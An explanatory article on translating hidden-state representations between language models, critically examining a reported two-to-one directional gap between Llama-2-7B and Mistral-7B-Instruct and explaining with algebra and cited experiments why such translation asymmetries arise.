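# Why translating representations between language models can work better in one direction than the other, and what that says about model similarity

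## What it means to translate one model's representations into another's

A language model computes a vector, an ordered list of often several thousand numbers, for each piece of its input and updates it at each stage of processing. Researchers call this vector a hidden state, or a representation. Two models that process the same sentence produce different vectors. A translator, or map, is a function that takes one model's vector for a text and estimates the other model's vector for the same text. Researchers fit translators to reuse analysis tools across models and to find out how similar two models are internally. The estimates are often better in one direction than in the other. In *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation*, Yang and Eshraghian (2025) got scores about twice as high translating from a general-purpose model into an instruction-tuned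 one as in the reverse direction. The meaning of such a gap depends a good deal on how researchers build and score the translators.

### Hidden states and the models that produce them

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Models differ in the number of layers and the length of the vectors. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compares five small open models that have vectors of 1,536 or 2,048 numbers and 17 to 49 layers.

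A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training data, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Within a family, developers usually release a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, which is the base model trained further to follow requests and hold conversations. Gabriel and colleagues used only base models. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) used seven instruction-tuned models from three families. When two models differ in family, size and tuning, each difference is a possible cause of a gap between them.

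### Why the raw numbers do not match

The 700th number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the 700th number in another's, because nothing in training fixes which coordinate carries which information. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that if you multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse of that matrix, every hidden vector changes but the network's final output stays the same. So two networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, a point that *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) also makes.

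In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the early layers of one image-recognition network to the later layers of another with no conversion between them. The error rate rose above 99%, compared with 43% for the intact network. Two models can still share the arrangement of their vectors, meaning which inputs lie close together and which lie far apart, and a translator uses that arrangement.

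### Fitting a translator

Researchers first run the same texts through both models while keeping the models' weights fixed. Gabriel and colleagues wrote 200 short inputs in ten categories, including facts, questions, source code and deliberate nonsense. The texts don't have to be identical. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied models that had each learned a single language, and paired sentences with their translations.

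Translation also requires choosing which layers to pair. A common rule pairs layers at the same relative depth, so that layer 12 of 24 goes with layer 16 of 32. Another pairs layers at the same distance from the output. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fixed a layer in one model and searched the other for the layer that correlated with it best. Sudakov and colleagues let the translator learn the pairing. Their translator drew on several neighbouring source layers for each target layer, and limiting it to one source layer per target made every retrieval score worse.

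Tokens need matching too, since two models usually split text at different places. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each token of the target model (the one translated into) with the first token of the source model (the one translated from) that ends at the same character or later. If the target splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", and the source splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", then "un" and "happi" both pair with "unhappi".

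Many researchers avoid the problem by using one vector per text. Sudakov and colleagues used the state of the last token, the only position where these left-to-right models can draw on the whole prompt. Gabriel and colleagues averaged over all tokens, after finding that in each of their transformers at least one way of picking a single token gave vectors that collapsed onto one axis. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support for averaging. It compared English sentences with their Italian translations inside the large model DeepSeek-V3, and found that the two versions' representations predicted each other better when averaged over many tokens than when taken from the last token.

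The last steps are to fit the map on some of the texts and score it on the rest. Gabriel and colleagues set aside code and non-English text, split the remaining 160 inputs into five groups, fitted each map on 128 inputs and scored it on the other 32, repeating this until every group had been the test set. Holding texts back is essential because a linear map between two spaces of 2,048 dimensions has about four million adjustable numbers. With only 128 training texts, it can generally reproduce the training targets exactly, whether or not the two models have anything in common.

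### What each kind of map can undo

The strictest map in common use is a rotation, which here may include a mirror reflection. It turns all the vectors together, preserving their lengths and the angles between them, so it can correct only for a different choice of axes. Both spaces must have the same number of dimensions, so researchers often reduce the number of dimensions first.

A linear map computes each target coordinate as a weighted sum of the source coordinates. It can stretch some directions, shrink or discard others, and map between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. An affine map, ŷ = Wx + b, also adds a constant vector b. Here x is the source vector, ŷ is the estimate of the target vector, and W is the table of weights. Adding b corrects for the two models' representations being centred at different points.

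Neural networks can also undo curved relations. Yang and Eshraghian's translator, for example, compresses a vector of 4,096 numbers to 512, processes it, and expands it again. But no map can recover information that the source does not contain. Acevedo and colleagues illustrate this with the parabola y = x², where anyone who knows x can compute y, but someone who knows only y cannot tell whether x was positive or negative.

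A more flexible map does not always give a better translation. Zhou and colleagues found that affine maps and neural networks came closer to the target vectors than a rotation did, but were worse at picking out the right sentence. In Gabriel and colleagues' results, the better method depended on the layer. At the final layer, rotations into a space shared by all five models found the right text 91 to 93% of the time, against 82 to 85% for unconstrained linear maps between pairs of models. In the middle layers, the unconstrained maps did much better, with 56 to 67% against 26 to 40%. The rotations probably don't explain all of their advantage at the final layer, because the shared space also kept only the 100 strongest directions of each model and pooled information from all five.

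In the same experiment, the two directions between a pair of models differed by up to 16 percentage points with free linear maps, but by at most 6 with translation through the shared space. The models and texts were the same in both cases, so the size of a directional gap depends partly on the translation method.

### How to score a translation

Four scores recur in this literature.

- Cosine similarity measures the angle between the translated vector and the target's own vector. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Length plays no part.
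- Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the two vectors, coordinate by coordinate. It depends on the target's scale: multiply every target vector by ten, refit the map, and the error grows a hundredfold although the translation is no worse.
- Explained variance, or R², removes that dependence by comparing the error with how much the target's vectors vary in the first place. A perfect translation scores 1. Giving the target's average vector for every text scores 0, and a bad map can fall below that on new texts.
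- Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts for which the translated vector lies nearer to the right target vector than to any other candidate. It depends on the number of candidates. Gabriel and colleagues used 32, so chance was about 3%.

These scores can disagree badly. If all of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction, a translator that always returns their average will have high cosine similarity, explained variance of about zero, and chance-level retrieval.

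Retrieval can also be measured in two ways, which are easy to confuse with the two directions of translation. Sudakov and colleagues report Recall@1, how often the true target vector is the nearest one to the translated vector, and Precision@1, how often the translated vector is the nearest one to the true target vector. For models of similar size, their translator scored 0.83 on recall and 0.97 on precision, with the same maps running in the same direction for both.

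### Two maps, and measures that have no direction

To compare directions, researchers fit two maps, one from model A to model B and one from B to A. They fit the second map separately instead of inverting the first, because each fit minimises error in a different space and often no exact inverse exists. For example, a linear map from 2,048 dimensions down to 1,536 permanently loses at least 512 of them. Chen and colleagues trained their two maps together, with a penalty that pushed each to undo the other, but still had two maps and two sets of scores. Because each direction counts separately, five models give 20 ordered pairs, and the seven models of Sudakov and colleagues give 42.

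Yang and Eshraghian call their two maps "forward" and "reverse", based only on which model they listed first. Chen and colleagues pair a smaller model with a larger one and call their maps "up" and "down", based on the models' relative sizes. The directional gap is the difference, or the ratio, between the two maps' scores.

Many studies of model similarity fit no map at all and use a symmetric measure, a score that is the same whichever model comes first. The best known is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. For each model, list the similarity between every pair of texts in a table, and centre the table so that averages drop out. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. In its linear form,

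CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold the two models' centred vectors, one row per text, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotating a model's vectors nor scaling them all by the same factor changes it. Exchanging X and Y does not change it either, so CKA cannot show a direction. Explained variance can. Kornblith and colleagues point out that any invertible linear change to the source's coordinates leaves it untouched, whereas stretching some of the target's coordinates alters it.

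Acevedo and colleagues tested this limitation of CKA on random vectors. They made noisy and partly collapsed copies of the vectors and compared the originals with the copies. A directed statistic showed that the originals predicted the copies better than the copies predicted the originals. CKA tracked the overall loss of similarity but did not detect this asymmetry.

CKA scores also depend on how the vectors are prepared. Zhou and colleagues compared the same models on the same sentences and got an average of 0.70 from vectors averaged over the sentence, but 0.36 from vectors matched word by word. The scores are hard to interpret without a control. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences so that the pairs no longer corresponded, the averages fell to 0.15 and 0.03.

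### Where the idea comes from

Translation between representations goes back to word vectors. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, fitted a linear map from the word vectors of one language to those of another, using the 5,000 most frequent words and their translations, and tested it on the next 1,000. The correct translation ranked first for 33% of test words from English to Spanish and 35% from Spanish to English, and for 27% from English to Czech and 23% from Czech to English. The method has therefore been scored separately in each direction from the start. Later work on word vectors often restricted the map to a rotation, which usually improved the results. Lenc and Vedaldi applied the approach to the internal layers of vision networks, using a method called stitching. They trained a small layer to connect the front of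 one network to the back of another, and measured how well the combined network classified images. The first two layers were interchangeable across the networks they tried, but later layers were less so.

### Why the direction of a gap is interesting

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They expect the convergence to strengthen as models get larger and learn from more data and more tasks.

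Researchers disagree about how far models' representations have already converged. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that similarity measures are inconsistent with one another. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is more sceptical. Zhou and colleagues report that model width and depth inflate similarity scores such as CKA, and that only agreement about close neighbours remains after a correction for chance.

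If two models had the same representation in different coordinates, a suitable map would translate well in both directions. If translation consistently worked better in one direction across reasonable maps and scores, that would suggest that one model's vectors carry information that the other's lack, which no symmetric measure could reveal.

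## The experiment that reported a two-to-one gap

Yang and Eshraghian first presented their experiment as a poster at New In ML, a workshop at the 2025 ICML conference, and released the full paper that November. When several language models work together, for example by criticising one another's answers, they normally exchange text. Each model turns its hidden states into words, and the next model builds new hidden states from those words. Yang and Eshraghian wanted to skip the words and put a translated hidden state straight into the second model. They noticed the gap because they trained translators in both directions, although most of the experiment uses only one direction.

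### The models and the translator

The two models were Meta's Llama-2-7B, a base model that Yang and Eshraghian call "general-purpose", and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned. Both date from 2023 and have about seven billion weights. Both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a difference in vector length can't explain the gap.

The translator compresses a vector to 512 numbers, applies an attention layer, and then expands the result. Transformers use attention layers to combine information from several vectors. If the translator receives one vector per prompt, as the description of the experiment suggests, the attention layer has nothing to combine and reduces to a linear map. The 512-number bottleneck probably matters more, because the translator will tend to lose detail if the target's variance is spread over many more than 512 directions.

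Training minimised a weighted sum of four errors:

total loss = translation + 0.5 × cycle + 0.3 × contrastive + 0.2 × distribution.

The translation term is the mean squared error. The cycle term penalises the translators if a vector doesn't return to its starting point when translated into the other model's space and back. The contrastive term rewards them for placing a translated vector closer to its own target than to the targets of other texts. Yang and Eshraghian describe the last term as preserving the distribution of the vectors, but give no formula for it.

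This loss could itself affect the two directions differently. Mean squared error depends on the target's scale, which can differ considerably between models. With the other weights fixed at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the translation term could dominate training in one direction and have much less influence in the other. The cycle term also ties the two translators together, so neither score simply measures how well a translator of this size could do alone. Yang and Eshraghian do not report the scale of either model's states, or whether they normalised them.

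They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training texts) at a constant learning rate. They don't report what the texts were, how many they used, which layer the vectors came from, or whether each vector was the last token's state or an average over tokens. The missing number of texts matters because a translator of this shape has roughly five million adjustable numbers per direction, enough to memorise a small training set.

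### Putting translated states into Mistral

To test whether translated states were useful, Yang and Eshraghian wrote pairs of prompts, one full and one short, on five topics: machine learning, quantum computing, photosynthesis, blockchain and renewable energy. For machine learning, the full prompt asked for a basic explanation and specific examples of uses in industry, while the short prompt was just "machine learning". Llama processed the full prompt, and the translator converted its state into Mistral's space. The only prompt Mistral received was the short one.

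The translated vector then entered Mistral's calculation through a blend,

h′ = 0.7h + 0.3v,

where h is Mistral's own hidden state and v is the translated vector. Yang and Eshraghian applied the blend in the last three layers, at the last three token positions, and only during the early part of the answer. They compared the result with what Mistral wrote from the short prompt alone and from the full prompt.

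Yang and Eshraghian print Mistral's outputs on the topic of machine learning. From the short prompt alone, Mistral gave a definition and listed types of learning. With the blend, it wrote about medical imaging, product recommendations and predicting when factory equipment will fail. They take this as a sign that the request for industrial examples had transferred from Llama to Mistral.

That may be right, but the experiment can't rule out simpler explanations. They didn't try blending in a translated state from the wrong topic, or a random vector of the same length, so the disturbance alone might have changed the answer. The printed example also comes from the topic with the highest vector similarity of the five. They judged the changes in content by hand, which they acknowledge is subjective, and their labels are not always consistent. They describe the machine learning change as a move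 from documentation to concepts in their results table, but from definitions to applications in their text.

Yang and Eshraghian also checked whether the blend hurt performance on tasks that need precision, such as writing code, formatting data, converting units and calculating compound interest. They found little harm, but report no scores and say the sample was small. An injection too weak to affect the answers would have given the same result.

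Two experiments from 2026 included the missing kind of control, and both give reasons for caution. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, translated states from a small model into a larger one of the same family and also tried a 30% blend. Their translated vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the target's, far above anything in the Llama and Mistral experiment, yet the blend cut accuracy from 8.8% to 4.9%. Putting the target model's own states through the same procedure did not change accuracy, so the procedure itself didn't cause the drop. Zhang and Xin used a weak target model and intervened about two thirds of the way through it instead of in the last layers, so their result doesn't refute Yang and Eshraghian, but it shows that a blend of this strength isn't always harmless.

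The other experiment, reported in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), translated representations of questions from two other models into the space of Mistral-7B. The translated vectors picked out the right question from 20 candidates 45 to 50% of the time. But when they were inserted into Mistral and it generated text, the text never matched the source question in 30 trials for either source model. Inserting the state of a deliberately wrong question produced one match in 30. The experiment used the base version of Mistral and completely replaced one hidden state at a middle layer, so again the conditions differ.

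The injection test's main limitation for studying the directional gap is that Yang and Eshraghian injected Llama's translated states into Mistral but never Mistral's into Llama. The evidence for a gap therefore consists entirely of cosine similarities.

### The gap and the authors' explanation

| | Llama to Mistral | Mistral to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity before training | −0.020 | −0.020 |
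| Cosine similarity after training | 0.758 | 0.375 |
| "Transfer average" | 0.683 | 0.339 |
| Spread of the transfer scores | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Average over the five topics | 0.538 | not reported |
| Tested by injection | yes | no |

The ratio of 2.01 to 1 is 0.683 divided by 0.339. Yang and Eshraghian conclude that "general-purpose models yield more transferable representations than instruction-tuned variants". In their view, general-purpose training gave Llama representations that carry over well to another model, while instruction tuning made Mistral's more specialised. They suggest using Llama-based systems as the source when models communicate through hidden states.

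The two-to-one ratio depends on the choice of score. A cosine of 0.683 corresponds to an angle of 47 degrees and a cosine of 0.339 to 70 degrees, so the ratio between the angles is only about one and a half to one. The squared cosine gives the share of the target vector's squared length that a translated vector can reproduce after the best possible rescaling. That share is 47% in one direction and 11% in the other, a ratio of about four to one. The same direction does better on all three measures, but none of them is the natural way to measure the gap.

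The gap could also come from the target model rather than the source model, as the explanation assumes. Translation from Llama to Mistral might score well because Llama's states are informative, or because Mistral's states are easy to predict. Suppose Mistral's average vector has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with a typical Mistral state, and the equivalent figure for Llama is 0.34. Two translators that always returned the target's average vector would then reproduce the published gap without learning anything about individual prompts. Yang and Eshraghian do not report how well the average vector scores.

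Cárdenas Piepereit ran into this problem when he averaged hidden states over all the tokens of a text. One early token dominated the average, so almost any two words, even randomly chosen ones, had a cosine of about 1.0. The effect can't have been that extreme in Yang and Eshraghian's data, because their translators would easily have scored near 1. But a milder version in one of the two models would be enough to produce a gap.

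### Numbers that do not fit together

The paper gives two averages for translation from Llama to Mistral. The one in the abstract is 0.538, the mean of five topic scores: 0.629 for machine learning, 0.594 for quantum computing, 0.539 for renewable energy, 0.535 for blockchain and 0.393 for photosynthesis. The two-to-one ratio uses the other average, 0.683, which is higher than any of the topic scores. Yang and Eshraghian don't explain which texts this higher average covers. If the five topics were a fairer test and the reverse score stayed at 0.339, the ratio would fall to about 1.6 to 1. The reverse score might well fall too, but they don't report it by topic.

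The transfer averages also may not be a separate test. Each is almost exactly 90% of the corresponding training score, so the ratio barely changes, from 2.02 to 2.01. New texts could produce such an even drop by chance, but without a description of the test texts, the second ratio adds little support to the first.

Yang and Eshraghian write that the forward direction had lower variance, and they use this as further evidence that general-purpose training gives more general representations. But their figures show a larger spread forward (0.041) than in reverse (0.037). The forward spread was smaller only as a share of the mean, 6% compared with 11%, because the forward mean was higher. Even that would be weak evidence of generality, since a translator that always returns the same vector can have very steady scores.

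The comparison with chance relies on an unexplained baseline of 0.1. For each topic they list an "effect size vs random", such as 6.29 for machine learning, which is the cosine divided by 0.1. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers have an average cosine of 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Their untrained translators, at −0.020, were close to that. So 0.1 is too high a baseline for random vectors. It may be much too low for real hidden states, which often share a common direction, so that even a translation of the wrong prompt could score well above 0.1. The effect sizes of five or six therefore have no clear meaning.

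The statistical claims also need care because all the test cases went through the same two trained translators. Yang and Eshraghian report a ratio of 2.01 ± 0.18, a large standardised effect and p-values below 0.001. The difference between the two directions is nearly nine times the reported spread across test cases. But if one translator had an unlucky starting point or needed more training, every test case would show the same deficit, and adding more test cases wouldn't reveal the cause. Repeated training from different starting points would, but they report no such runs. Insufficient training is a particular concern here because Yang and Eshraghian observed that the reverse translator improved more slowly. They say that both translators had converged, but they give only one pair of loss values, a fall from 13.375 to about 4.5, without separate figures for the two directions.

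Some of these discrepancies may be writing errors. For example, the reference list includes John Smith and Jane Doe among one cited paper's authors, apparently as leftover placeholders. An error in describing a result doesn't make the result wrong, and a difference as large as 0.758 against 0.375 probably reflects something real about these two training runs. But the discrepancies make it hard to tell what the runs measured.

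### One pair of models, several differences

Even if the gap is real, there is little reason to attribute it to instruction tuning. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct also come from different developers, were trained on different data and use different tokenizers. Results from a single pair of models can't separate the effects of these differences.

It is also not entirely clear which Mistral model the experiment used. The abstract and conclusion name Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the description of the experiment says Mistral-7B, which is the name of the base model. This is probably loose naming, because the same sentence contrasts general-purpose with instruction-tuned models. But if the experiment did use the base model, neither model was instruction-tuned and the explanation fails. The paper also doesn't report whether the prompts included the formatting that Mistral-7B-Instruct learned to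 expect around a user's request. Leaving it out could make the model's hidden states less typical of how it normally works.

Directional gaps also occur between models that are both instruction-tuned. Gorbett and Jana translated late hidden states between pairs of such models and used the target model's output stage to answer 100 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 48% when translating from Llama3-8B to Qwen2.5-7B and 68% in the other direction. On their own, Llama scored 58% and Qwen scored 70%. Gorbett and Jana attribute the gap to translation working better when the source is the stronger model.

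That explanation predicts the wrong direction for Yang and Eshraghian's pair. Mistral-7B generally did better than Llama-2-7B on benchmarks, so it should have been the better source. The two results aren't contradictory, because answering a question correctly and matching the target's vector are different tests, and a capable source has an obvious advantage only in the first. But they show that a gap between two models reveals little about its cause, since the same kind of asymmetry appears even without a difference in tuning, and one explanation doesn't fit both experiments.

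### The missing comparisons

No replication of the experiment or reply to it appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The study also seems to have had little influence on work with the same practical aim. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys methods for passing internal states between language models, based on searches up to 15 July 2026. Its table of eighteen main works leaves out Yang and Eshraghian's, although their method fits Liu's criteria, but includes Cache-to-Cache, a different method whose paper has a title very similar to theirs.

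A replication should be inexpensive because both models are public and the translator is tiny by current standards. The first step would be to train each translator several times, score it on texts kept out of training, and compare that score with the score from always predicting the target's average vector. Measuring retrieval accuracy would also help, since a translator that returns the same vector for every prompt would score poorly on it.

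If the gap remained, the next step would be to add a third model. Translating from Llama and from Mistral into the third model would show which is the better source, and translating from the third model into each of them would show which is the easier target. Yang and Eshraghian's claim predicts that Llama would be the better source. If Mistral were the easier target but Llama were not the better source, the original gap would reflect how predictable Mistral's states are more than how general Llama's are.

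Neither comparison would isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because Llama and Mistral would still differ in other ways. The natural way to isolate it is to compare each base model with its own tuned version (Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct).

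## What the mathematics says about direction

Translation can work better in one direction than the other even when neither model's representation is more general. A few lines of algebra show how most of the causes work, and a control experiment can detect each one.

### Explained variance as a projection

Let X and Y again hold two models' centred vectors, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate. Translating from X to Y by least squares means choosing the weights W that minimize the total squared error ‖Y − XW‖².

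Each column of XW is a weighted sum of the columns of X, so it must lie in the space that those columns span. The best estimate of a target column is the closest point in that space, which is the column's perpendicular projection onto it. Write PY for the table of projections. The errors are perpendicular to the projections, so by Pythagoras's theorem ‖Y‖² = ‖PY‖² + ‖Y − PY‖², and the share of the target's variance that the translation reproduces is

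R²(X→Y) = ‖PY‖² / ‖Y‖².

Kornblith and colleagues derive this formula with the letters the other way round. For the reverse translation, let Q be the projection onto the columns of Y. Then

R²(Y→X) = ‖QX‖² / ‖X‖².

Both the numerators and the denominators differ, so the two scores have no reason to agree.

These formulas apply to the texts used for fitting, where overfitting alone can create a gap between the two directions. With 1,800 texts, translating from a model with 2,048 dimensions to one with 1,536 will usually give a perfect fit, but the reverse will have errors. The examples below assume enough texts that overfitting doesn't matter.

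Kornblith and colleagues also show what R² consists of. A method called canonical correlation analysis finds the direction in X and the direction in Y along which the two models correlate most strongly, then the next strongest pair, and so on. R² is the average of the squared correlations, weighted by how much of the target's variance lies along each direction. The simplest case is one in which the paired directions are the coordinates themselves, so that coordinate xᵢ correlates only with yᵢ. If the correlation is ρᵢ, then xᵢ reproduces a share ρᵢ² of the variance of yᵢ, and

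R²(X→Y) = Σ ρᵢ² var(yᵢ) / Σ var(yᵢ).

The reverse score uses the same correlations but weights them by var(xᵢ).

### A two-to-one gap from variances alone

Suppose each model has just two coordinates:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance in Y | 9 | 1 |
| Variance in X | 4 | 6 |

The scores are

X→Y: (9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.82

Y→X: (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.42.

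This is a gap of nearly two to one, although each correlation is equally strong from either side. It arises because Y has 90% of its variance in the direction that the models share, while X has 60% of its variance in the direction that they barely share. Symmetric measures show no gap. CKA is about 0.51 whichever model comes first. Mutual information, the amount that knowing one representation tells you about the other, is 1.74 bits both ways if the values follow a normal distribution. Rescaling every coordinate to a variance of 1 removes the gap, and both directions then score 0.5.

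A target with a few dominant directions is easy only if the source can predict those directions, so the target's effective dimension alone does not determine how well it can be predicted. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, calculate effective dimension as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along a representation's main directions. They also found that changing a vision network's spectrum during training changed its directional gap with brain recordings. In the example, the effective dimension is 1.2 for Y and 1.9 for X, and Y is the easier target. Exchanging Y's two variances leaves its effective dimension at 1.2 but lowers the X-to-Y score from 0.82 to 0.18.

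In real models, the paired directions rarely coincide with the coordinates, so rescaling the coordinates one by one isn't enough. The full control is whitening, which rotates the vectors onto their main directions and rescales each of those to a variance of 1. For two models with the same number of dimensions, both scores then equal the unweighted average of the squared canonical correlations, so any gap in linear R² disappears.

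Whitening is a good control but a poor measure of similarity, because it gives tiny directions as much weight as large ones. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image-recognition network from different random starting points, and tested how often different similarity measures matched a layer in one copy to the same layer in another. CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, explained variance (added over both directions) succeeded 45.4% of the time, and the average squared canonical correlation succeeded only 10.6% of the time. The sizes of a representation's directions therefore carry information about the network. A gap that vanishes after whitening reflects a difference in which directions are largest in each model, but doesn't show that either model lacks anything.

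### When one representation contains the other

In a simple case of containment, Y is a copy of X's first coordinate and leaves out the second. X predicts Y perfectly, but Y predicts only the first coordinate of X, and scores 0.4 with the variances above or 0.5 after rescaling. No rescaling can raise this score to 1 as long as the second coordinate varies at all. Acevedo and colleagues tested a larger version, comparing random vectors of 100 components with vectors that kept only some of the components. They could tell which vector contained the other by using a directed statistic based on the ranks of near neighbours.

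Containment can also be nonlinear, as when y = x². If x and −x are equally likely, a flexible map scores 1 from x to y but 0 from y to x, because its best guess for x is always zero. A linear map scores 0 in both directions because x and x² are uncorrelated, so a linear translator can fail to detect containment.

A gap between linear scores can also suggest that one representation contains more information than the other when both contain the same information. Let X hold a single number x from a standard normal distribution, and let Y hold the pair (x, x²). Each determines the other, but a linear map scores 1 from Y to X and only one third from X to Y, because x² has twice the variance of x and no linear function of x predicts it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes the same problem in vision models. It predicts a model's representation from known factors,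 such as an object's position, and notes that a factor the model encodes faithfully along a curve will still score low. If a gap shrinks when a flexible map replaces the linear one, curvature caused part of the gap.

The distinction between mutual information and conditional entropy makes containment more precise. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the number still needed by someone who already knows Y. Mutual information is the saving, and it is the same from both sides:

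I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Let x be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let y = x². Specifying x takes 2 bits and specifying y takes 1. Knowing x determines y, but knowing y still leaves 1 bit to specify, the sign of x. Either way, knowing one variable saves 1 bit in specifying the other. The saving is equal in both directions for any two such variables, so their conditional entropies differ by exactly as much as their total entropies: H(X|Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(Y). Acevedo and colleagues argue on similar grounds that mutual information alone isn't enough to compare two models, because each representation combines shared content with directions specific to that model.

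This is difficult to apply to neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input. Similarly, if two language models each give every text a different vector, either vector identifies the text, so a big enough lookup table could translate perfectly both ways and both conditional entropies would be zero. In practice, therefore, a claim of containment is about what a particular kind of map can recover after training on a limited number of texts.

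Containment is also the cause most likely to reflect a difference in generality. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. These networks can compute the same function through different hidden representations, some specific to the task and some not. Explained variance was lowest when predicting a task-agnostic representation from a task-specific one, and high in the opposite direction. Yang and Eshraghian's explanation requires this pattern.

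But the extra content in a representation may not be useful. If we add a third coordinate to X in the first example, with a variance of 10 and no relation to Y, the X-to-Y score stays at 0.82 while the Y-to-X score halves to 0.21. X now looks like a much more general source than Y, even if the new coordinate is pure noise. To connect containment with generality, researchers would have to find out what the extra content is and whether it helps with other tasks.

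### Maps from narrow models into wider ones

A linear map from a model with p dimensions produces vectors that span at most p dimensions. If the target model has more, R² can't exceed the share of the target's variance that lies in its p highest-variance directions. This ceiling depends on how the variance is distributed. For a map from 1,536 dimensions into 2,048, it is 0.75 if all the target's directions have equal variance, and about 0.96 if the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A map from 2,048 dimensions into 1,536 has no such ceiling.

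A bottleneck inside the translator, such as the 512-number bottleneck Yang and Eshraghian used, has the same effect even between models of equal width. If the step after that bottleneck is linear, the translator can reproduce at most the share of the target's variance that lies along its 512 highest-variance directions. This limit could be considerably lower when translating into the model whose variance is more spread out.

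Width has another effect if models store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives a formula for the explained variance between two networks that hold the same features in different mixtures. If the mixtures are random and the features are independent and equally strong, the formula reduces to roughly the source's width divided by the number of features. With 10,000 features, a source with 1,536 dimensions would score about 0.15 and one with 2,048 would score about 0.20. The wider model would score a third higher as a source, even though both models encode the same features.

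A simple control is to reduce both models to the same number of main directions before fitting. Gabriel and colleagues did this for their shared space, which may be one reason their directional gaps were smaller there.

### Shrinkage and crowded neighbours

Retrieval accuracy has a separate directional problem. The formula for R² implies that the total variance of least-squares translations is R² times that of the real target vectors, so the translations vary less. In the first example, the translated vectors have 82% of the target's variance in one direction but only 42% in the other. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, prove a related result for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The spread of the translated training points along their main axis never exceeds that of the targets, even without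 the penalty.

Translated points therefore crowd towards the average, which distorts the search for the nearest target. If the queries x have an average of zero, the average squared distance from a query to a fixed candidate y is ‖y‖² plus the average of ‖x‖². Candidates near the centre are therefore closer to the queries on average, and a few of them, known as hubs, become the nearest neighbour of many queries. Shigeto and colleagues show that hubs get worse when the candidates are more spread out than the queries, which shrinkage causes.

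To fix this, they translate the candidates into the query's space instead of translating the query. They tested the fix on 10,000 random vectors with 3,000 dimensions, making two different random projections of each vector into 300 dimensions. They fitted maps on 8,000 pairs and searched among the other 2,000. Translating the query found the right partner 13.8% of the time, while translating the candidates found it 87.6% of the time. The skewness of the retrieval counts, which is high when a few candidates are retrieved for many queries, fell from 24.19 to 0.46.

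The two spaces in this experiment were statistically alike, so neither representation could have been more general. The difference depended on whether the translated vectors served as queries or as candidates. Shigeto and colleagues found the same effect with word vectors. When they searched for the English translations of Czech words, the right word came first 0.7% of the time if they translated the query vectors and 31.5% of the time if they translated the candidate vectors. They saw the same trend with English as the source language.

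This may explain why Sudakov and colleagues' translator did worse on recall, which uses translated vectors as queries, than on precision, which uses them as candidates.

When researchers compare translation from A to B with translation from B to A, they normally use the translated vectors as queries both times, so hubs can lower both scores. The effect is probably larger in the direction with the worse fit, because a worse fit shrinks the translated vectors more. A modest gap in explained variance can therefore become a larger gap in retrieval scores. Neural translators may also be affected, since *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) makes the same argument for neural networks whose training objective resembles ridge regression.

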